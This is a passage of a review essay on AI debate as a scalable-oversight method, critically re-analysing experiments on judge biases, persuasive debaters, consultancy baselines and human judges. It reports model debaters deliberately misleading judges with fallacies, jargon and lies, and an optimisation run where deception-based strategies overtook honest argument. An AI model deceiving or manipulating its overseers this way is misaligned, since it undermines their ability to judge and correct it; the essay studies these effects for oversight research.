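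Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates, taking turns to speak first. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker should win about 145 debates, and more than 161 wins would be statistically significant. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would predict. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. These were the strongest and weakest debaters, so o3 probably won most of their debates whether it spoke first or second.

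However, the design allows another explanation. Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's earlier answer, then chose which side to argue. The other model took the remaining side. Models tended to choose the side that the described judge would like, but the actual judge had no such views and was told to be objective. When the model that chose its side also spoke first, the second speaker often had to defend the answer that models give when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku may well have leaned towards that answer too. Across the sequential debates on a question, it picked the same side 86% of the time on average.

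Carro and colleagues could not measure accuracy because their questions have no correct answers. Kenton and colleagues did measure it, and found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. The two findings are compatible because an advantage for the second speaker helps the correct answer as often as it hurts it when each speaker defends the correct answer half of the time. The advantage should still reduce accuracy somewhat, as position bias does, so Kenton and colleagues' result suggests that it was fairly small for their judges.

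Order swapping cannot be used as a correction here because it would put the second speaker's replies before the statements they answer. The experimenter has to run a new debate with the roles reversed.

### Longer speeches and higher ratings

Khan and colleagues encountered length bias while trying to improve their debaters. In one of their methods, critique-and-refinement, a second model criticises a draft speech and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten speeches won more debates than the baseline, but they were often much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved.

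They then ran a tournament on 291 questions with six debaters, made by instructing GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write 100, 200 or 300 words per speech. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. They ranked the debaters by Elo rating, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Ratings rose notably with the number of words.

The debaters argued both sides of each question, so the longer speeches did not win by having easier answers to defend. But they also had room for more quotations, and the ratings do not show whether the judge was responding to length or to the extra evidence. Khan and colleagues describe the result as a preference for longer speeches over shorter, more truthful ones. The ratings show only that longer speeches persuade this judge more often, not whether its verdicts became less accurate.

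Asking debaters for speeches of equal length does not remove the problem, because Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested, so the researchers rejected speeches whose length fell outside a fixed range. With that limit, debaters were less persuasive when they used critique-and-refinement than when they used best-of-N sampling, which generates N candidate speeches and uses the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive.

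The length limit is especially important for the claim that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. Without it, the persuasiveness rankings would partly have measured length. These rankings may also reflect a judge's preference for text from related models. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, and speculated that judges prefer the writing of their own model family. Khan and colleagues found that some debaters changed rank when the judge changed, but saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model. Such a preference can't explain the main accuracy figures, because they come from debates between two copies of one model.

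*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) varied the word limit for both sides together, from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, a second argued forcefully for a false one, and a third saw the two in random order and picked between them. Each side gave one speech and could not reply.

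Their measure is the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all its verdicts. If a judge is wrong on 30 questions out of 100 and always equally confident, the result is 30%. If its confidence is instead 0.5 when wrong and 0.9 when right, the result is 15 / (15 + 63), or about 19%. For most of the models, this figure was lowest at limits of around 90 to 120 words. At higher limits the models diverged, with Mistral 7B becoming easier to mislead again and Phi-4 staying comparatively hard to mislead.

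Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short speeches contain too little detail to tell truth from falsehood, and that very long ones overwhelm the judge with rhetoric. That may be right, but only the debater for the false answer was told to be persuasive, so a higher limit gave extra room to the only side that was trying to win. The experiment also did not test whether judges prefer the longer of two speeches, since both sides always had the same limit. The result is still a warning for debate research, because two studies can each give their debaters equal limits and still report different accuracies if one allows 100 words and the other 300.

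### Rhetorical tricks and human judges

The tests so far mostly concern habits that model judges show without anyone trying to exploit them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *OSCAR*, tested whether a debater can deliberately exploit human biases. They preregistered their hypothesis and planned analysis, then recruited 400 people. They excluded 31, mostly for reading faster than 400 words a minute, a cutoff they had not preregistered.

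The debates concern four short detective stories with known culprits. One model accuses the culprit, and another accuses an innocent person whom many readers of the story had suspected. Each side recounts some facts, makes its accusation, and then gives a rebuttal. Each participant read one debate but not the story, and earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit.

In the manipulated debates, one side used one of four techniques in its accusation and rebuttal:

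- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts from that side's opening speech as the frame for everything else;
- fallacies such as straw men and false dilemmas, which a judge may overlook;
- legal and forensic jargon that adds nothing to the argument;
- verbosity, which makes the case longer and adds a second supporting reason.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones. The culprit's accuser used the technique in half of the manipulated debates, and the opponent used it in the other half. Overall, the techniques moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers also showed every debate to six AI models and published each model's verdict. In half of the cases, the model had already sided in the plain debate with the speaker who used the technique in the manipulated version, so the last column counts only the verdicts that could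 still move towards that speaker.

| Technique | Shift in people's verdicts | 95% interval | Model verdicts that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 26 of 48 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 23 of 48 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 23 of 48 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 25 of 48 |
| All four | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 | 97 of 192 |

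The combined shift is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but none of the four techniques has a significant effect by itself, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Verbosity comes closest to significance, but it also adds a reason and more facts, so people who responded to it may have been responding to the added evidence rather than the length.

When the first speaker used a technique, 67% of people sided with the first speaker, and when the second speaker used one, 50% did. The combined estimate of 8.6 points is half of that difference, and it assumes that a technique helps either side equally. In the plain debates, 71% sided with the first speaker, so compared with those debates, the techniques helped only the second speaker. However, only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 71% could easily be off by 10 points.

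Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on the models. They regenerated each manipulated debate until at least one of the six models moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The experiment therefore shows that such speeches can sway people, but not how often ordinary debaters would produce them. The selection distorts the models' results even more, because a model whose verdicts vary at random will sometimes move towards the manipulated side, and the procedure keeps those cases and discards the others.

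The models still differed greatly under the same selection. Of the 32 verdicts that could change for each model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed 4, GPT-5.4 changed 23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 24. Bias measured in one model judge is evidently a poor guide to bias in another, which is a reason for caution about applying results from GPT-4-Turbo to other judges.

The researchers also report a large effect of speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the culprit's accuser spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the gap could mean that the first two stories were easier. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second was 51% and 29%. Two stories with the same order can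 therefore differ by 22 points, which is as large as the reported effect of order.

### When a bias changes the comparison

The techniques changed people's verdicts but barely affected their accuracy, which was 51% in the plain debates and 52% in the manipulated ones, because the experimenters gave the techniques to the debater accusing the real culprit as often as to the opponent. If only the debaters accusing innocent people had used them, accuracy would probably have been 8 or 9 points lower. A bias lowers the accuracy of debate much more if the side with the wrong answer exploits it more often. Training could well produce this imbalance, since a debater with little evidence has more need of jargon and fallacies. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use, so their results don't settle whether it would.

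Whether a bias changes debate's lead over consultancy depends on how strong it is in each protocol. Techniques such as jargon might mislead judges more in consultancy than in debate, because a consultant has no opponent to object to them. Liu and colleagues tested only debates, and the length tournament of Khan and colleagues had no consultants. Only the tests of position bias and overconfidence covered both protocols.

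A bias of equal strength in both protocols still changes the size of debate's lead. If position decides a fifth of the verdicts in each protocol, and the answers appear equally often in each order, a true accuracy of 85% in debate is measured as 78%, and a true accuracy of 65% in consultancy is measured as 62%. The lead falls from 20 points to 16. In such an experiment, position bias could create a false lead for debate only if it were stronger in consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues found it to be stronger in debate.

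## Model judges who cannot see the source text

Khan and colleagues measured 76% accuracy for debate with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The judge was therefore as capable as the debaters and lacked only the text. The experiment tests whether debate can get information to such a judge, but it doesn't test how debate works when the judge reasons less well than the debaters.

### How the experiment worked

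The researchers kept only the hard QuALITY questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Judges are therefore unlikely to have lost points because the official answer was wrong. But hard questions, which most hurried readers got wrong, tend to have a wrong answer that looks plausible at first sight. A judge who guesses from the question alone may do worse on these than on ordinary questions, which would enlarge debate's lead over naive judging.

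The model judges answered two sets of these questions, one of 400 and one of the 47 that the human judges also answered.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidates for each speech. Another copy of the model, which like the judge had not seen the story, chose the most persuasive one. In debates, this second copy read each candidate next to a placeholder reply with no arguments in it, and estimated how likely it was that the candidate argued for the correct answer. The candidate with the highest estimate went into the transcript.

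Each debate had three rounds. Debaters had instructions to make their case in the first round, attack the opponent's argument in the second and answer the opponent's attack in the third. Each consultancy also had three rounds, and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant between rounds. The judge then read the transcript, with each quotation marked as verified or unverified, and reasoned step by step before naming an answer.

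Models that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded, even when the instructions told them not to. A concession gives the judge the right answer, so it raises accuracy without testing the judge. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by using the most tempting wrong answer and by tuning the experts' instructions for persuasiveness instead of judge accuracy. Tuning for persuasiveness discourages concessions because they lose debates, whereas tuning for accuracy would have rewarded them. Small changes in wording still mattered, and one rewording of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on a further 3% of the questions.

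### Accuracy on the two question sets

| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judging | 48% | 47 |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 47 |
| Debate | 76% | 47 |
| Debate | 75.6% | probably 400 |
| Judging with the full text | 92.5% | probably 400 |

The paper gives the last two figures without naming a question set. Judging 400 questions in both orders produces 800 verdicts, and 605 and 740 correct verdicts out of 800 round to these percentages. Judging 47 questions in both orders produces 94 verdicts, and no number of correct verdicts out of 94 rounds to either percentage.

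With 47 questions, the standard error of the debate score is about 6 points. Naive judging at 48% is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and consultancy at 54% is barely distinguishable from it. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Khan and colleagues also report that debate closed 60% of the gap between naive judging and judging with the text. If that figure refers to GPT-4-Turbo on the 400-question set, naive accuracy there was about 50%.

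On the larger set, debate beat consultancy with every judge model tested. Debate accuracy rose with the judge's ability, while consultancy accuracy hardly improved. Letting a model question the debaters between rounds lowered accuracy.

### The result under each control

The GPT-4-Turbo judge read every debate in both orders, so a preference for one position cannot have produced the 76%. This verdict is measured.

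Khan and colleagues did not report a consistency-filtered comparison, but its likely result can be inferred. Filtering divides a score's distance from 50% by the share of questions on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This cannot lower a score that is above 50%, so debate's filtered score is at least 76%. Consultancy is only 4 points above chance, so its filtered score could reach 76% only if the judge were consistent on about 15% of consultancies or fewer (4 / 0.15 is about 27). A judge with little position bias and a habit of agreeing with the consultant is surely more consistent than that. Filtering each protocol separately would therefore almost certainly leave debate ahead. This inference doesn't cover the stricter comparison on questions where the judge is consistent under both protocols.

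That comparison requires both verdicts for each question. Khan and colleagues published their code, which anyone could use to generate new transcripts, judge them in both orders and save the verdicts and probabilities. They also published the debates that their human judges read. Repeating the experiment exactly would require the version of GPT-4-Turbo they used in late 2023.

Transcripts were capped at 900 words, so debate does not win simply by giving the judge more to read. An experiment on the 400 questions, with up to six rounds, provides stronger evidence of this. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high regardless of the number of rounds, and model judges generally did best after only one or two. At the usual limit of 150 words per speech, a one-round debate has at most 300 words, a third of the allowance for a full consultancy.

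The word limits still let one side write more than the other. But GPT-4-Turbo's speeches clustered around the 100-word target, and both debaters had the same instructions, so a large and systematic difference in length is unlikely.

Consultancy became more accurate with extra rounds of questioning, and correct and incorrect consultants both became less convincing. Khan and colleagues suggest that the questions made the judge less inclined to agree. Debate's lead therefore depends partly on the number of rounds, and would probably have been smaller after six rounds than after three. Khan and colleagues chose three because debaters need that many to make a case, criticise the other side and respond to criticism.

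Debate's lead over consultancy at every confidence cut-off was measured in the separate test on the human judges' transcripts. In that test, GPT-4-Turbo had to answer immediately so that the researchers could read off its probabilities. In the main experiment, where it scored 76%, it reasoned step by step before answering. Applying the result at every cut-off to the main experiment is therefore an inference.

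The experiment tested only the assigned form of consultancy, which is weak and not a fair baseline. Selecting the best of 16 speeches also widened debate's lead, to 22 points, by raising accuracy in debate to near its best and lowering accuracy in consultancy to near its worst.

### Quotations and rebuttals

Debate is supposed to help the judge through rebuttal, but the debaters in this experiment also quote the hidden text. To see how much the quotations contribute, Khan and colleagues let debaters and consultants use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. In both settings, the judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone.

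Explanations made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues found that they mostly help the expert defending the wrong answer, who can use them to make a misleading passage sound relevant. With quotations alone, that expert has only whatever support the story contains. They kept the explanations in the main experiment because such transcripts are more natural for people to read.

Removing the debaters' own words and leaving only quotations raised accuracy. This suggests that rebuttal is not the main source of debate's gain, because it is hard to explain what is wrong with an argument using only quotations. But a well-chosen quotation can still contradict an opponent, so the experiment does not remove rebuttal completely.

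In the first round of a debate, each debater writes without seeing the other's speech, so the judge of a one-round debate reads a case for each answer but no replies. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. A third round therefore brought them no benefit, and even the replies in the second round seem to have added little. For weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy fell significantly after the second round.

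However, one result could mean that replies gradually expose the false answer. As the rounds went on, the model that selected speeches gave the debater with the wrong answer lower probabilities and the debater with the right answer higher ones. But this model compared each new speech with a placeholder instead of a real reply. The final judge read the real replies, and its accuracy did not increase with more rounds. I put more weight on the judge's accuracy, since that is what debate is supposed to improve.

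The judge also relied heavily on the software's verification marks. Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and relabelled one debater's verified quotations as unverified. With the final version of the judge's instructions, accuracy was high when the relabelled quotations came from the debater defending the wrong answer and low when they came from the debater defending the right one. They acknowledge that their results hold only where debaters can provide verified evidence, because otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story.

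Debate's lead over assigned consultancy can still be real if it comes from evidence. But this benefit requires only an advocate for each answer, so two consultants who never read each other's speeches could also provide it.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

To test whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of best-of-N selection and critique-and-refinement. The debaters played 40 matches on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and received Elo ratings based on their wins. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on the separate set of 400 questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters had higher ratings. In the tournament, debaters also did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating.

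The persuasiveness ratings depend most on the underlying model, so they may measure how well a debater reads the story as much as how well it argues. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, rarely used unverified quotations. The trend also appears when the only debaters are Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with different amounts of best-of-N selection, but selection also increased the number of verified quotations. A higher rating in this experiment therefore partly reflects a debater's ability to supply evidence.

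For consultants, the trend goes the other way, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Let c be the share of correct consultants whom the judge believes, and W the share of all consultants whom it believes, when half of them are correct. The judge's accuracy is then

c + ½ − W.

If the judge already believes nearly every correct consultant, added persuasiveness mostly leads it to believe more incorrect ones, and each additional point of persuasiveness lowers accuracy by about a point. Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones, and suggest that training with human feedback had already made the models good at defending right answers. Correct consultants may also have had less room to improve.

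When two copies of a model debate each other, one side's gain is the other's loss, so accuracy can rise or fall as both become more persuasive. The rise in accuracy with debate is therefore more informative than the fall with consultancy.

The result depends on which model selects the speeches. GPT-4-Turbo was both the selector and the main judge, so best-of-N selection favored speeches that matched the judge's own preferences. When GPT-4-Base selected the speeches instead, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, and the link between a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy weakened. But GPT-4-Base may be a bad selector because it has a strong position bias.

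Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, and they too were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. These judges also found speeches more persuasive when GPT-4-Turbo had selected them. With best-of-16 selection, a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater beat the same model without selection 77% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 73% when Claude 2.1 judged and 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The trend therefore isn't confined to the judge that selected the speeches, although it may be strongest with that judge.

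### A small rerun

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the experiment with the published code. GPT-4 Turbo again played every role, but Fleming did not use best-of-N selection. He tested each arrangement on 40 questions, at a total cost of about $60.

| Arrangement | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judging | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant with the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
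| Consultant with the right answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| Judging with the full text | 34 | 85% |

Fleming reports an average of 57.5% for consultancy, but the counts for right and wrong consultants average 65%. Using the 65% figure, debate leads consultancy by 17.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 32 points, assuming the verdicts are independent. Debate leads naive judging by 42.5 points, which is much too large a gap to be chance. The rerun therefore supports both of Khan's comparisons and shows that debate can do well without best-of-N selection.

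Fleming does not discuss the order of the answers. With 40 verdicts for 40 questions, the judge presumably read each transcript once. If the rerun used Khan's single-order setting, with the correct answer always first, a preference for the first answer could have inflated the scores. But a strong preference is unlikely, because it should also have raised naive accuracy, which was only 40%.

The judge tended to agree with consultants, believing 39 of the 40 correct ones and 27 of the 40 incorrect ones, or 82.5% overall. If this tendency adds a constant to the judge's log-odds of believing a consultant, removing it would raise consultancy accuracy from 65% to about 81%, almost level with debate. The estimate is fragile, because it would drop to 71% if the judge had believed 37 correct consultants instead of 39. Even so, a large part of debate's lead in the rerun could come from the judge trusting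 a lone consultant too much.

### Hidden texts and newer judges

Two experiments from 2025 hide QuALITY texts from newer model judges. Neither includes naive judging or consultancy, so they are relevant only to the claim about persuasive debaters.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used Qwen 2.5 models as debaters and judge. They started with 35 short instructions for how to argue, such as using logical deduction, flattery or lies. In each of 20 generations, debaters using these instructions competed, and a model wrote variations on the more successful half of the instructions. Every pair of debaters argued both sides and took turns speaking first, in speeches of at most 150 words. With the smallest model and ten questions, an instruction's Elo rating correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions.

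This extends the trend to another family of models, with controls for order and length. But the experiment deliberately kept one group of inept strategies, which probably strengthened the correlation because those debaters were bad at everything. The same model also debated, judged and wrote the new instructions, so the result does not show whether the trend holds for a judge with different preferences. In a 100-question run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can reward deceptive strategies.

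*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as debaters and judges on 20 QuALITY questions. Judges with higher general ability were right more often, but the debaters' general ability made little difference to how often they misled the judge. Under Khan's trend, stronger debaters would lead to fewer wrong verdicts. However, an experiment with only 20 questions could easily have missed a moderate effect. General ability is also not the same as a rating earned in debates.

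Other recent experiments compare debate with consultancy but differ too much from Khan's to count as replications. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) found that debate outperformed consultancy on questions about images where the two experts disagreed. Carro and colleagues used much newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave the debaters no information that the judges lacked.

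## Human judges

Short debates did not significantly raise people's accuracy on QuALITY questions in two 2022 experiments by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues. Each debater gave one speech in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and could add a single rebuttal in *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

These judges could also read the story itself for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues, who hid the story from their own judges, suspect that Parrish's judges learned more from skimming it than from the debaters' snippets. They also point out that, unlike Parrish's judges, theirs could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Neither feature can be essential, because human judges later did very well in Khan's debates, which always had three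 rounds and, in one version, no questions from the judge. Access to the story is the most likely explanation for the null results, although the debates may also have been too short.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

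Debaters were randomly assigned the answers they defended. They wrote their opening statements simultaneously, and after that debater A always spoke before debater B. The order of the two answers was therefore random, but no debate was rerun with the order swapped.

Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Consultants had twice the limit for each, and the judge could question them after every speech.

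The judge also chose when to stop. If p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

This rewards judges for reporting their true confidence and charges them a little for each extra round.

| Experts and protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
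|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| People, assigned consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, assigned consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the judges' confidence and their accuracy.

With human experts, debate leads by 10 points (p = 0.04). The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21 points, so the size of the lead is very uncertain.

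Longer transcripts cannot explain why debate judges did better, because the debates were shorter. Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of the average number of rounds. But debaters used more of their allowance in each round. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average number of characters per round gives debates about 89% as much expert text as consultancies, and about 61% as much text quoted from the story.

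Debate's advantage over consultancy is clearer in the judges' probability scores than in their accuracy. A judge who answers 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of the consultancy figure, so even without it the consultancy judges would have scored slightly better by always answering 50%, although 74% of their verdicts were correct. This is because the score is logarithmic, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. A judge who assigns 95% to the wrong answer scores −4.3.

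Debate did not eliminate overconfidence. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in debate and overconfident in consultancy.

Part of debate's lead comes from judges trusting consultants too much. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have believed about 88% of the honest ones to reach 74% accuracy overall. If this bias shifts judges' log-odds by a constant amount, removing it would raise consultancy accuracy to about 77% and cut debate's lead from 10 points to 7. This inference suggests that the bias explains less than half of the lead.

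The debate and consultancy sessions were not fully comparable. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, after some participants had changed. The judges who remained had more experience by then, but they had gained it in debates. The difference between the protocols is still significant in a statistical model that allows for differences between judges, though only just (p = 0.0487).

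That model does not account for repeated questions. The researchers sometimes ran several sessions on one question, averaging about one and a half per question. Verdicts varied as much within questions as across the whole set, whereas verdicts on the same question would have tended to agree if some questions were much easier than others. The repetition therefore probably did little to make the evidence look stronger than it is.

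### Why GPT-4 debaters made no difference

When GPT-4 supplied the arguments, judges were 2 points more accurate with consultancy than with debate. Because there were so few sessions, the 95% interval for debate's accuracy minus consultancy's runs from about −15 to 10 points. The experiment found no gain from debate, but it can't rule out a gain almost as large as the one with human debaters.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.5 for people.

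GPT-4 was also a poor liar, which made consultancy look better. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can catch a consultant in a bad lie but can never be fully sure that one is honest.

Debate accuracy rises from 78% with GPT-4 experts to 84% with human experts, who are more skilled, while consultancy accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Khan and colleagues later found a similar trend with more persuasive models. But neither change is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in much more than persuasiveness.

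### Avoidable mistakes

Michael and colleagues read every session with human experts in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and recorded the causes of the error, allowing several per session. The percentages they report correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

In 11 of the 24 debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In eight, the judge ended the debate too soon, either after one round or right after switching answers, so nobody could respond to the reasoning behind the final verdict.

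Michael and colleagues consider this last kind of mistake easy to fix. An experimenter could require another round after the first and after every change of mind, or reward correct verdicts more generously. If this had corrected all eight verdicts, debate accuracy would have been about 90%. The researchers estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was roughly 92.5%, because the debaters doubted some of the official answers. The same rule could have corrected the verdicts in at most three consultancies, so better judging might widen debate's lead.

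The typical failure in consultancy is harder to repair. In 13 of the 25 cases, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Participants discussed tactics such as asking a consultant to extend particular quotations or to disprove a rival account of the story. These sometimes worked, but they require the judge to guess where the missing evidence might be.

### GPT-4-Turbo debaters with human judges

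Khan and colleagues used people as judges and GPT-4-Turbo as the expert, again selecting the most persuasive of 16 candidate speeches. They trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and explained their verdicts best. They did not choose judges for accuracy, and they gave them no feedback after the initial training.

The main test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgements. Debate and consultancy each had an interactive version, in which the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds, and a static version, in which the judge only read a finished transcript. GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions in the static consultancies.

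People were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. The difference was significant in the static version (p = 0.001) and barely significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Debate accuracy was identical in both versions, so the gap was presumably narrower with interaction because people were more accurate in consultancy. They may ask a consultant more useful questions than GPT-4-Turbo does. The two gaps could also differ by chance.

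The 60% for naive judging comes from a separate experiment, with 24 questions and 480 judgements. The sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but this is very unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. Even if naive accuracy typically varied by 30 points from question to question, the average over 24 questions would have a standard error of only about 6 points. Debate's lead over naive judging on hidden texts is therefore better supported than its lead over consultancy.

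Answer order is unlikely to have affected either result much. The researchers randomised the position of the answers, and their human judges showed little position bias except in naive judging. Consistency filtering is impractical with people, since a judge will remember a debate they have already read. Human judges can still be influenced in other ways, as the 2026 experiment with rhetorical tricks showed.

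At every confidence cut-off in the main test, human judges' remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, so debate's lead does not depend on hesitant judges crossing the 50% line. Khan's judges were underconfident in debate at all confidence levels, whereas those of Michael and colleagues became overconfident near certainty. The difference may be partly because Khan's judges could not give answers above 95%.

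Pooling several people's verdicts raised accuracy under every protocol, by up to 10 points. Weighting each verdict by the judge's confidence raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%, still ahead of consultancy. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, repeated votes slightly lowered consultancy accuracy. Voting helps a group of people more than it helps one model answering repeatedly, because different people make different mistakes.

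The causes of wrong verdicts were similar to those in the earlier human debates. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from the consultant. Judges could not stop too early because every session had three rounds. Khan and colleagues adopted this rule partly because stopping too early had led to wrong verdicts in the earlier debates.

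Another experiment used two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Human judges were less accurate in these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, which supports the claim that more persuasive debaters help human judges too. However, accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, even though their Elo ratings from model judges were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. A debater's persuasiveness to models therefore seems to be only a rough guide to its persuasiveness to people.

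### Short speeches, long speeches and equal transcripts

Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with human judges. The first four had no enforced word limits, so any advantage for debate could have come from its longer transcripts.

The fifth experiment compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350 words, using 32 questions and 578 judgements. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments, so making the speeches more than three times as long changed it by at most 6 points. People seem to need far less text than the longer speeches contained, although nine of the 16 survey respondents said that longer arguments were easier to judge.

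The sixth experiment was the first to give consultants twice the debaters' word limit, and judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy. With 16 questions and 318 judgements, the experiment was too small to measure a small effect of length precisely. But the main test used the same word limits, and judges' accuracy was 10 points higher with debate.

This and the shorter debates of Michael and colleagues are good evidence that people do not do better in debate simply because they have more to read. They don't show that people respond to rebuttals, and in the same survey, 13 of the 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotations.

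### How much 47 questions can show

The 953 judgements cover only 47 questions, and about five people judged the same question in each version of each protocol. If GPT-4-Turbo missed the best quotation on a question, all five were likely to judge it less accurately, so their verdicts are not five independent pieces of evidence about debate.

The experiment's design reduces this problem. Every judge received the same batch of questions and saw each question under only one protocol. Hard questions and weak judges therefore affected debate and consultancy about equally, and their effects mostly cancel when the two are compared. The remaining risk is that GPT-4-Turbo happened to debate well, or mislead well as a consultant, on these particular questions.

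Suppose this leaves a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same question under the same protocol. With five verdicts per question, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large as it would be with independent verdicts, and the standard error is 1.34 times as large. If the published p-values were calculated as if the verdicts were independent, correcting them would raise the p-value for static protocols from 0.001 to about 0.014, and the one for interactive protocols from 0.048 to about 0.14. The static result would probably survive this correction, but the interactive one might not.

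The preparatory experiments provide a better safeguard because they used other questions. Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in six of them, and debate came out ahead in all six, as it did in the main test. These seven comparisons covered 175 questions in total. If the protocols were equally good, the chance of debate winning all seven would be 1 in 128. The size of the lead is uncertain because the models, instructions and word limits changed between experiments, but its direction doesn't depend on the final 47 questions.

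### Contested claims about COVID-19 and climate

People who judge debates about obscure science-fiction stories start with almost no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges with strong opinions, using factual claims about COVID-19. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

The researchers surveyed 650 people and selected 68 judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Judges gave a verdict before and after each three-round session. The researchers balanced true and false claims across both protocols, so a general tendency to answer "true" cannot explain the result.

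Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The final gap is 10 points, but debate judges were already almost 2 points ahead before they read anything, so the two changes differ by about 8 points.

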